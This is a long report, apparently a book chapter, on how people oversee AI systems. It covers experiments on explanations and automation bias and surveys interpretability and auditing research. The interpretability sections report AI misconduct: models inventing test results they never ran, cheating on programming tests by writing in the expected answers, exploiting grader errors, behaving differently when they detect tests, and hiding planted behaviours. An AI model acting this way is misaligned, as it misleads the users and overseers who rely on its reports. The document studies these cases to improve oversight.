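Among 7,706 people who all had an AI system's advice, adding explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.16. The standard deviation describes how much people in the same group typically differ from one another. If it were 11.5 percentage points, for example, the improvement would be about one point.

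The advice itself seems to matter much more. When Haag compared people who had both advice and explanations with people who had no help, the difference was 0.52 standard deviations.

Even the figure of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers did not explain how they assigned people to groups or excluded many participants from the analysis. The effect of explanations was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk. In those with the lowest risk it was 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The small average does not seem to hide large effects in opposite directions, because the results were fairly consistent once Haag set aside five unusual ones.

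The analysis compares these studies on accuracy alone, so it cannot show whether the people who gained had caught more errors or had simply accepted more advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two. In the study, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, specifications and the verdict of an AI model, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half of them also saw a written explanation. Independently of that, half saw two more verdicts from the same model, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone.

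| What the researchers added | Right advice rejected (false-alarm rate) | Wrong advice rejected (detection rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 30.1% → 25.4% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts | 30.2% → 25.3% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Their rejection of wrong advice fell slightly but stayed near 40%, and the drop could easily be due to chance. People made more correct decisions with explanations because they accepted more advice from a model that was usually right, not because they caught more of its errors.

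By the break-even rule for overriding a system, the participants' overrides did more harm than good, because they rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. Even the most accurate group, which saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts, was right only 66.9% of the time. Its members would have been right more often if they had accepted all the advice.

Showing people the separate verdicts reduced the detection rate, because people took agreement between the verdicts as confirmation. When the verdict from the photographs matched the verdict from the specifications, people who could see this accepted 80.0% of the right advice and rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 70.8% and 37.5% for people who could not see it. The agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, since Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the model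 was right equally often whether or not its two verdicts matched. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict hardly changed what people did.

Disagreement between parts of a system may predict errors in real use, and people might learn to respond to it if they found out which outputs were wrong. The participants received no such feedback, so although the experiment shows that people can mistake agreement for evidence, it does not show that they could never use disagreement well.

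Mishra and colleagues suggest that explanations didn't help people catch errors because they described how the system reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. They cite an earlier experiment in which showing people how a model made its predictions could make them less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they focused on the model's reasoning and neglected the case itself.

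### Explanations that sound convincing

A fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer as much as in a right one. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to judge whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI system that was right about ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people had the AI system's help.

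| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped people most when the system was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they increased trust in the system without helping people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Some of the differences between displays are small enough to be due to chance, but when the system was wrong, written explanations hurt performance significantly more than the bare prediction did.

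The language model's explanations misled people by treating ambiguous features in the photograph as signs of whatever the system had predicted. The model rarely invented features. In one case, the system mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the language model cited the mole's mismatched halves as evidence. That was a fair description of the mole, and doctors do consider asymmetry a sign of melanoma, so someone without medical training had little reason to doubt the conclusion.

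The form of an explanation can matter to experts too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues of radiologists who used a language model. The radiologists diagnosed most accurately, and relied on the model more appropriately, when it gave step-by-step reasoning. They were at greater risk of following wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because it includes claims about the image, which radiologists can check by looking at it.

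### Evidence that people can check for themselves

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each considered eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was used to build it. An AI system labeled each claim true or false, gave its level of certainty, and offered participants two documents on which it had based its verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

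The researchers expected that explaining the system's uncertainty would help people notice its mistakes. One group read these explanations, which pointed out where the documents conflicted with the claim or with each other. A second group read ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty figure.

| Group | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
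| Uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The group that read about uncertainty used the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing. A doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), reports the same results, but it reprints the paper, so they still come from only one experiment.

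All three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, using about twice as many of the right ones. The used-car buyers did much worse, accepting roughly 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. Warren and colleagues think the documents explain the difference. Almost two-thirds of their participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

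This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it without a group that had no documents. People could also choose "do more research" merely because they were unsure, so avoiding a wrong verdict was easier for them than for an overseer who has to replace it with the right answer.

Evidence is not always enough either. The used-car buyers had photographs and specifications, but these are not enough to establish what a car is worth. By contrast, one of the windmill documents directly contradicted the claim. Evidence helps most when the overseer can tell what it implies, as a radiologist can with a head scan.

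Explanations also seem to have replaced some checking. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Checking less did no measurable harm here, but it could if an explanation misrepresented its sources. Convenience also affects how much people check. These participants could read the documents beside the verdict, whereas in earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, people opened only about 10% to 28% of them.

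### Knowledge of the subject

An overseer who knows the subject can compare an explanation with what they already know. Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 153 primary care doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of skin diseases. This was much harder than telling a melanoma from a mole, and without help the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI system's suggestions raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with them.

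The researchers conclude that expertise protected the doctors. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can evaluate an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may be convinced partly by the explanation itself.

This account is reasonable, but the doctors' accuracy only weakly supports it. The doctors were right only about one time in nine, so wrong suggestions could not have lowered their accuracy much even if every doctor had adopted them.

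A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task. More of the students were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as giving correct answers only when the AI system was correct. But a person who ignored a wrong suggestion and then made a different mistake would also fit this definition, so it measures a mixture of deference and lack of skill. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people had done worse than others before they saw any advice.

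The distinction may not matter much for an overseer, who needs both the independence to reject a wrong diagnosis and the skill to replace it. But it does matter to a hospital deciding what to teach. More practice in diagnosis would help doctors who lack skill, while doctors who diagnose well but give in to the software need something else.

Adding explanations to the AI's prediction did not clearly make the doctors more accurate. An MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), says that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their average accuracy did rise more with the prediction alone (25.8 points) than with written explanations (17.7 points), but the difference could be due to chance. With written explanations, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI help (a correlation of 0.49, compared with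 0.08), which can help them judge when to ask a colleague.

### Training in what AI systems get wrong

Teaching people about a system's limitations is an obvious remedy for automation bias, and it is close to what the AI Act means by AI literacy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, which covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

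The researchers gave 44 of these doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with their usual references. The researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

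Doctors given recommendations with no planted errors scored 84.9% on average, while those given errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis of doctors given errors was also right less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points. The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores in the three cases with correct recommendations, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points.

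The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Neither that freedom nor the 20 hours they had spent learning about the weaknesses of the advice prevented the errors from affecting the results.

The trial cannot show what the training achieved, because both groups had received it. Untrained doctors might have lost 30 points or only ten. A companion trial with 60 doctors, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also enrolled only doctors with training in AI. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to give it to only some doctors, then show both groups the same mix of right and wrong advice. They would also have to report how often each group rejected the right advice, since a course that made doctors suspicious of all advice would help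 them avoid errors but deprive them of much of the system's benefit.

Another objection is that the doctors might have done just as badly if a textbook or a senior colleague had given them the same wrong advice, in which case it would be misleading to blame a bias towards automation. The trial cannot settle this because it did not vary the source of the advice. It also had no group of doctors who worked without advice, so part of the 14-point difference may come from not receiving three correct recommendations rather than from being misled by three wrong ones.

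The objection is about why the doctors made mistakes. The result is just as worrying for oversight, because an overseer who would also have believed a wrong textbook has still failed to catch the system's error. But the right remedy depends on the cause. If people trust machines too much, they need to learn about machines. If they accept any plausible advice when they are short of time, more time or a second source to check will probably help them more than warnings about AI.

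### Accuracy figures and warning lights

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the same team later tried giving doctors information about the recommendations while they worked. In the randomized trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time, everyone's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

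Half of the doctors saw two additional things. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which lists registered trials, describes how the light worked. Three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

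- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident, though a standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result among the experiments with trained doctors. But the researchers always gave the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

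The accuracy figure was an overall record, so doctors could not use it to decide which recommendations to reject. If they were better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, the light was probably responsible, though the figure may have helped them remember to take the light seriously.

The trial's main result does not establish that the doctors were better at telling right advice from wrong, because it averages over cases with both. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a doctor would expect from a good system, so distrusting all advice more would have harmed the doctors' results less than it would in a hospital. Other language models may also detect deliberately planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, especially if they tend to make the same mistakes. The warning light could then show green for a mistake the models share, and it is useful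 only to the extent that it tracks actual errors.

People do not seem to check for themselves whether a cue such as stated certainty is related to accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Yet Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that the system was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. Participants who followed the certainty figure were therefore relying on something unrelated to whether the verdict was right, much as the used-car buyers did when they reacted to agreement.

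Mishra and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people became better at telling right advice from wrong when they learned how likely a particular piece of advice was to be correct, or in what kinds of cases the system was accurate.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

A person who forms her own opinion first has an independent answer to compare with the system's output, though she learns nothing about the system itself. Xu and colleagues tested whether this helps by randomly assigning both the doctors and the members of the public to one of two orders. Some people answered alone and then again with the AI system's advice. Others answered with the advice from the start and then reconsidered after it had disappeared from the screen.

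The order made almost no difference to the accuracy of people's final answers. The estimated difference was half a percentage point for the public and two points for the doctors, and both could easily be due to chance. But when the advice came first, the share of people who met the researchers' definition of deferential rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, which was not statistically significant, and by 19.0 points among doctors who saw written explanations. Xu and colleagues also report that both groups did worse on the cases the system got wrong if they had seen its advice first.

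These results are compatible because the system was right about roughly 10 of the 12 photographs. People who deferred to it could lose accuracy on the few it got wrong and make up for the loss on the rest. Average accuracy over all cases therefore doesn't show what people do when the system fails, which is what matters for oversight.

Columbia DBMI's article concludes that doctors' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first. This overstates the evidence. The definition of deference is imperfect, and the two groups differed in more than the order of advice and judgement, because one gave its final answers with the advice on the screen and the other without it. Still, when errors are serious, it seems sensible for overseers to form their own judgement first, because this reveals disagreements with the advice that they might otherwise miss.

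Zewe's article suggests having users state a diagnosis before the AI system proposes other conditions to consider. This takes more time because users do the whole task themselves before they get any help.

### How overseers choose what to check

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided which outputs people would examine. Overseers often have to decide this themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science, in four groups of three. They received 82 student answers that an AI system had already marked, along with model solutions, and had 20 minutes to check the marks, or slightly less than 15 seconds per answer.

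Most participants started by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the system's. All four groups later said this was inefficient. One participant said the layout of the answers had made them fall back into old grading habits. Others felt frustrated or useless because they were repeating work the system was supposed to do for them.

Participants did not propose looking for the system's weak spots until they reflected on the task. They thought it would be most likely to make mistakes on unusual answers and on answers it had given no marks or full marks. Some also wanted to focus on cases where a mistake would matter most, such as a student who had narrowly failed. Others preferred to check whatever was easiest or most enjoyable.

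The participants were guessing at the system's weak spots, because nobody had told them what kinds of mistakes it made. One said that knowing more about the system would have made it easier to shift from grading to overseeing. When the groups designed their ideal screens, they asked for confidence scores, accuracy figures and explanations. One participant would have started with the answers the system was least confident about, "where they need me most".

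The other experiments give some idea of which of these requests would help. A grader could use an overall accuracy figure to decide how much checking was worthwhile, but not which answers to check. An explanation justifying each mark might simply make the marks more convincing. An explanation that pointed to the sentence that had earned the mark would be more useful, because the grader could then judge that sentence herself. Confidence scores, or error rates for different kinds of answer, could help her choose which answers to check, but only if someone had confirmed that they tracked the system's mistakes.

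The researchers did not measure how many errors the participants caught, so the workshops cannot show which approach works best. Regrading everything was a reasonable way to begin because it gave participants an independent judgement of each answer, but they could not carefully regrade 82 answers in 20 minutes. They could have graded ten randomly chosen answers without looking at the system's marks, then spent the remaining time on the answers they thought most likely to be wrong. A sample of ten would miss many errors, but if several graders pooled their samples over a term, they would learn where the system was weak, including in places nobody had thought to check.

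## What can interpretability methods tell an overseer about a model's inner workings?

Graders who pool their checks can learn where an AI system is weak, but only after it has made mistakes. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, partly because they hope to find weaknesses sooner. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies image models, calls a model a glass box rather than a black box, because people can see every number inside it but don't yet know what the numbers mean.

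A model's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations are the values it computes from a particular input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a long list of activations for every token. The haemorrhage software similarly computes activations for the parts of a scan. Most interpretability methods look for meaning in the activations.

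### Reading a property with a probe

The simplest method is the linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post, explains it with a network of only three neurons, the units that each produce one activation. A researcher gives the network many texts about cats and averages the activations. Suppose the result is 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To score a new text with activations h₁, h₂ and h₃, she multiplies the matching numbers and adds them up:

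score = 0.8 × h₁ + 0 × h₂ + 0.35 × h₃

A text with activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 scores 0.825, and one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08, so the first is more likely to be about cats. In practice, researchers also use texts about other topics, so that the score does not just reflect what all texts have in common.

If a probe works on new texts, the activations contain information correlated with cats. The correlation can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may be detecting something that often accompanies cats, such as talk of pets. Testing it on texts about dogs could reveal this. Second, the model may not use the information. For example, a probe might use the haemorrhage software's activations to identify which scanner took an image, even if the scanner had no effect on what the software flagged.

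### Splitting activations into features

A probe can detect only what someone has thought to look for. Feature methods are meant to list what is in the activations without anyone choosing in advance what to look for. Researchers once hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many neurons seem to respond to several. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 "bread".

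To separate such combinations, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, or features, and rebuilds each activation h from a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature, each a is how active that feature is, and most of the a's are zero. A person or another model then names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

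The evidence for a feature's name is again a correlation, and the name may be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text that is neither. Different teams have also produced different dictionaries of features for the same model.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which the features, or the pattern of when each was active, stayed fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when researchers used the features as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers edited features to change the output. Good scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that the real features are meaningful, though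 the results do not prove that they are meaningless.

Single neurons may be easier to understand than researchers had thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata thinks that a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars detects pointy objects, because it also responds to cats' faces but not to a dobermann's. Researchers had treated the neuron's response to both foxes and cars as a sign that the model packs concepts together arbitrarily. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools and a random sample of 500 neurons, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning.

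Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpreting neurons one at a time can give a complete picture. A neuron for pointy objects could mean something different, and possibly dangerous, when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. The objection applies to feature dictionaries too. Finding a feature for a particular bias gives a researcher reason to investigate that bias, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

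### Tracing how an output came about

Attribution graphs are meant to show how the model got from its input to its output, which neither a probe nor a list of features shows. They estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output through later features.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Testers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool disagreed. In the attribution graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The model had apparently worked out the sum in advance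 and reported its own result.

A graph like this gives an estimate of what caused the output. It shows roughly how the output would respond to a tiny change in each feature, but a large change might have a different effect. If the dictionary lacks a feature or someone has misnamed one, the graph will contain the same error. It also explains only one output, and the model might handle the next sum differently.

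### Changing an internal state to see what happens

Researchers get more direct causal evidence by changing a model's activations while it runs. If the output changes as they predicted, the state they altered can influence the output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second estimates the activation from that text alone. The researchers train both models to bring the estimate as close as possible to the original. They can then read the text, edit it and turn the edited version back into an activation.

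In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The text readout included "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in that text, changed related words, and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. With a strong enough change, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

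This is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, but interventions can also mislead. A strong change can put the model into a state it would never reach by itself, and the result then doesn't show what normally happens. Any large disturbance might also change the output, so researchers need to compare their change with a random one of the same size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this comparison in a different test, where the instructions rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the readout produced more odd numbers than random changes did.

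A failed intervention is not strong evidence that a state has no effect. When the researchers replaced the activation instead of adding to it, the rhyme changed in a smaller Claude model but not in Opus 4.6. The plan may be spread over several tokens or have more influence at another layer.

### Can an investigator find a planted behaviour?

Researchers test whether such methods can uncover hidden flaws by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether an investigator finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. One copy subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another tried to make users emotionally attached to it. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to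 confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all.

The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that each model had a planted behaviour but not what the behaviour was. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and another model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts for every combination of model and tool.

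| Tool added to ordinary chat | Does it use internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that the model continues as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the first words of the answer already supplied | No | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

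The three best tools used only the model's behaviour, and they worked because a helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Five tools that used models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned their behaviour from conversations. They lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

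One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On one model with this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in only one of 16 attempts with chat alone. When it could also see which features were active, it noticed some that concerned AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded eight times. The features helped, but two of the tools that used only behaviour succeeded 15 times each.

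Steering models towards honesty did harm because it often made them admit to faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time. Nor do any of the success rates show how often the investigator would have accused a harmless model, because every model tested had something to find. A company deciding whether to release a model would need to know how often the investigator makes false accusations as well as how often it succeeds.

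*Pando* (2026) gives a reason to insist on comparing interpretability tools with methods that use only a model's behaviour. A tool that seems to read a model's internals may work only because it involves better prompting, in which case the investigator might have learned as much by asking the model. In the paper's tests, when models explained their decisions faithfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every method that used internals. Methods that use internals can therefore add the most when a model's own explanations are missing or false.

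### Biased medical answers and a hidden objective

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in models that were closer to those a hospital might worry about. Some models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers from each model, questioned the model, and tried to describe its bias.

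All three internal tools tested helped the auditor find the racial bias. On one medical question, a readout of the activations included "minimal" and "minimizing" as well as words about the patient being Asian, which pointed to both the group affected and how the model treated it. However, steering towards honesty made the auditor less successful at finding the age bias. The auditor did well without internal tools when a model often mentioned the patient's group in its visible reasoning.

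Text readouts can reveal a cause that lists of features miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in the model that graded its answers. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the grader supposedly scored such recipes higher. Using text readouts, an AI auditor could discover why the model had such habits without seeing any training data. The features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not what connected them.

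The readouts did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. They also added nothing when the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the documents describing the grader's errors. An ordinary search there for "reward model", the technical name for the grader, usually found the answer almost at once. The readouts could still help most outside overseers, who cannot search a company's training data, but these overseers would need access to the model's activations.

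Results like these can depend on how the researchers made the models. Wang and colleagues found that some ways of planting a behaviour also damage a model's ability to hold a conversation or answer medical questions. Internal tools revealed more about less damaged models in some cases and less in others, though these were only correlations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool that works on planted behaviours will also work on behaviours that arise naturally.

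One flaw that nobody had planted gives some grounds for optimism. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the text readouts referred to the language of the eventual answer well before the answer began, and in the Russian case, before anything in the message plausibly suggested Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples in the training data. The readouts helped them make a good guess about the cause of a problem that was already visible in the answers.

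### How Anthropic has used internals in its assessments

Anthropic now uses interpretability methods when it assesses models before release, partly to check whether a model's activations suggest that it has detected a test when its answers never mention one. If a model behaves differently in tests, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether text readouts can detect this in Claude Opus 4.6. They took readouts at 50 random points in the model's side of each conversation and flagged the conversation if any readout referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in ten of the 16 sets of tests they examined, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test in its answers. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations from inside the company, and both were about designing tests.

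Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It tended to fall when they made the test questions more realistic, and it rose or fell when they steered the activations towards or away from patterns associated with testing. This is reasonable evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the researchers advise using it only for comparisons. A figure of 20% in one set of tests and 10% in another suggests a difference, but neither number is the probability that the model "believes" it is in a test.

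Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes a broader search. An AI investigator with text readouts of the model's activations searched conversations that the company's monitoring had already flagged for places where the activations suggested something the model had not written. Claude sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed them.

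In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version had won decisively in its test runs, although it had no means of running code. A careful user could have worked out from this that the result was invented. The readouts, which described a report of an experiment that had never taken place, also suggested that this was not simply a mistake, because the model's activations represented the result as invented while it was presenting the result as real.

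Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated a significant problem with the model's aims, but it was judging its own product. The activations all came from an early version of the model. The investigator looked only at conversations that had already seemed suspicious, so the search could not have found a problem that left the model's behaviour looking normal.

Other assessments have used internals in similar ways. In April 2026, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included large-scale monitoring of activations from training. In June, Anthropic said its analyses of Claude Mythos 5's internals suggested that the model was aware that certain reckless actions broke the rules, even as it took them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company's newest models voiced suspicion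 of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict, and it combines interpretability with monitoring during training, reviews of internal conversations and testing by outsiders.

The text readouts contain many false claims about the text the model has just read, such as naming a historical source that the text does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and that claims which recurred over several tokens were more often true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was computing. The method also generates about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, which takes so much computation that the researchers consider it impractical to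 examine every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### From a feature to a warning a radiologist can use

Researchers with access to the model gain this knowledge first. A hospital usually has no such access to its haemorrhage software, and a radiologist would have no time to read activations anyway. A finding can help her only if someone turns it into a statement about the scans she sees.

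Suppose the vendor's researchers find a feature that lowers the software's score and is most active when a scan contains the bright streaks left by metal surgical clips. The feature's number alone would not help a radiologist. The researchers would first have to switch the feature off, rerun the software on some scans, and see whether it flagged bleeds it had missed. The feature might lower scores without ever taking one below the threshold for a flag, and then they would have nothing to warn her about.

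If the feature does cause missed bleeds, the vendor or the hospital could next measure how many by running the software on 100 past scans that showed both clips and a bleed. If it flagged 60 of them, compared with 84% of all bleeds in Geneva, they could warn the radiologist that the software misses about four in ten bleeds in patients with metal clips, so a missing flag shouldn't reassure her. She can see the clips before she knows whether there is a bleed, so she can tell when the warning applies.

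The warning now depends on a count of errors rather than on the feature. The hospital could have made that count without access to the software's internals, though interpretability would have supplied the guess that clips mattered.

The invented test result in Anthropic's assessment is a real finding that someone could translate this way. A programmer can use it without knowing anything about activations. If the model cannot run code in a session, she should disregard any test results it reports.

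Translation can fail even when the investigator has the evidence. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expected. One of the active features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not look for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces relevant evidence but doesn't make the investigator more successful.

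That investigator was an AI model, and people might do better or worse. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Those teams had auditing tools and only had to find out what was wrong, whereas a radiologist has a queue of patients. A trial of the warning about clips would have to take place during radiologists' ordinary work and compare missed bleeds and false alarms with and without the warning.

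## Can an overseer rely on evidence that the system itself supplies?

Few overseers will ever read a model's activations, so besides the output they usually have only what the system provides with it, such as a confidence score, an explanation, the text of its reasoning or a log of its actions. This evidence is easy to get and often useful. But it comes from the same system as the output, so one fault can corrupt both.

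### Why agreement can add so little

Suppose the haemorrhage software mistakes a calcification for blood. Its heat map will probably highlight the calcification, because that is what produced the flag. If a language model then describes the result, the radiologist may read that a bright area is consistent with fresh bleeding. The flag, the heat map and the sentence agree, but all three depend on the same misreading of the scan.

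How much a check adds depends on how often it supports right outputs and how often it supports wrong ones:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of right outputs it supports ÷ share of wrong outputs it supports)

In Geneva, about three flags in four were right. If the software's explanations looked convincing for 98% of right flags and 90% of wrong ones, a convincing explanation would raise the chance that a flag is right only from 75% to about 77%. A second radiologist who read the scans without seeing the flags might report a bleed in 95% of the rightly flagged scans and 10% of the wrongly flagged ones. If she found a bleed, the chance would rise from 75% to about 97%. She would be a much better check than the explanations because she would seldom support wrong flags, even though she would also support slightly fewer right ones.

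With the same invented figures, the software's own evidence is more informative when it counts against the flag. An unconvincing explanation would accompany 2% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones, so seeing one would lower the chance that the flag is correct from 75% to about 38%. A radiologist who sees the heat map highlight the skull has a good reason to doubt the flag, even though the same software produced the map.

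### Stated confidence

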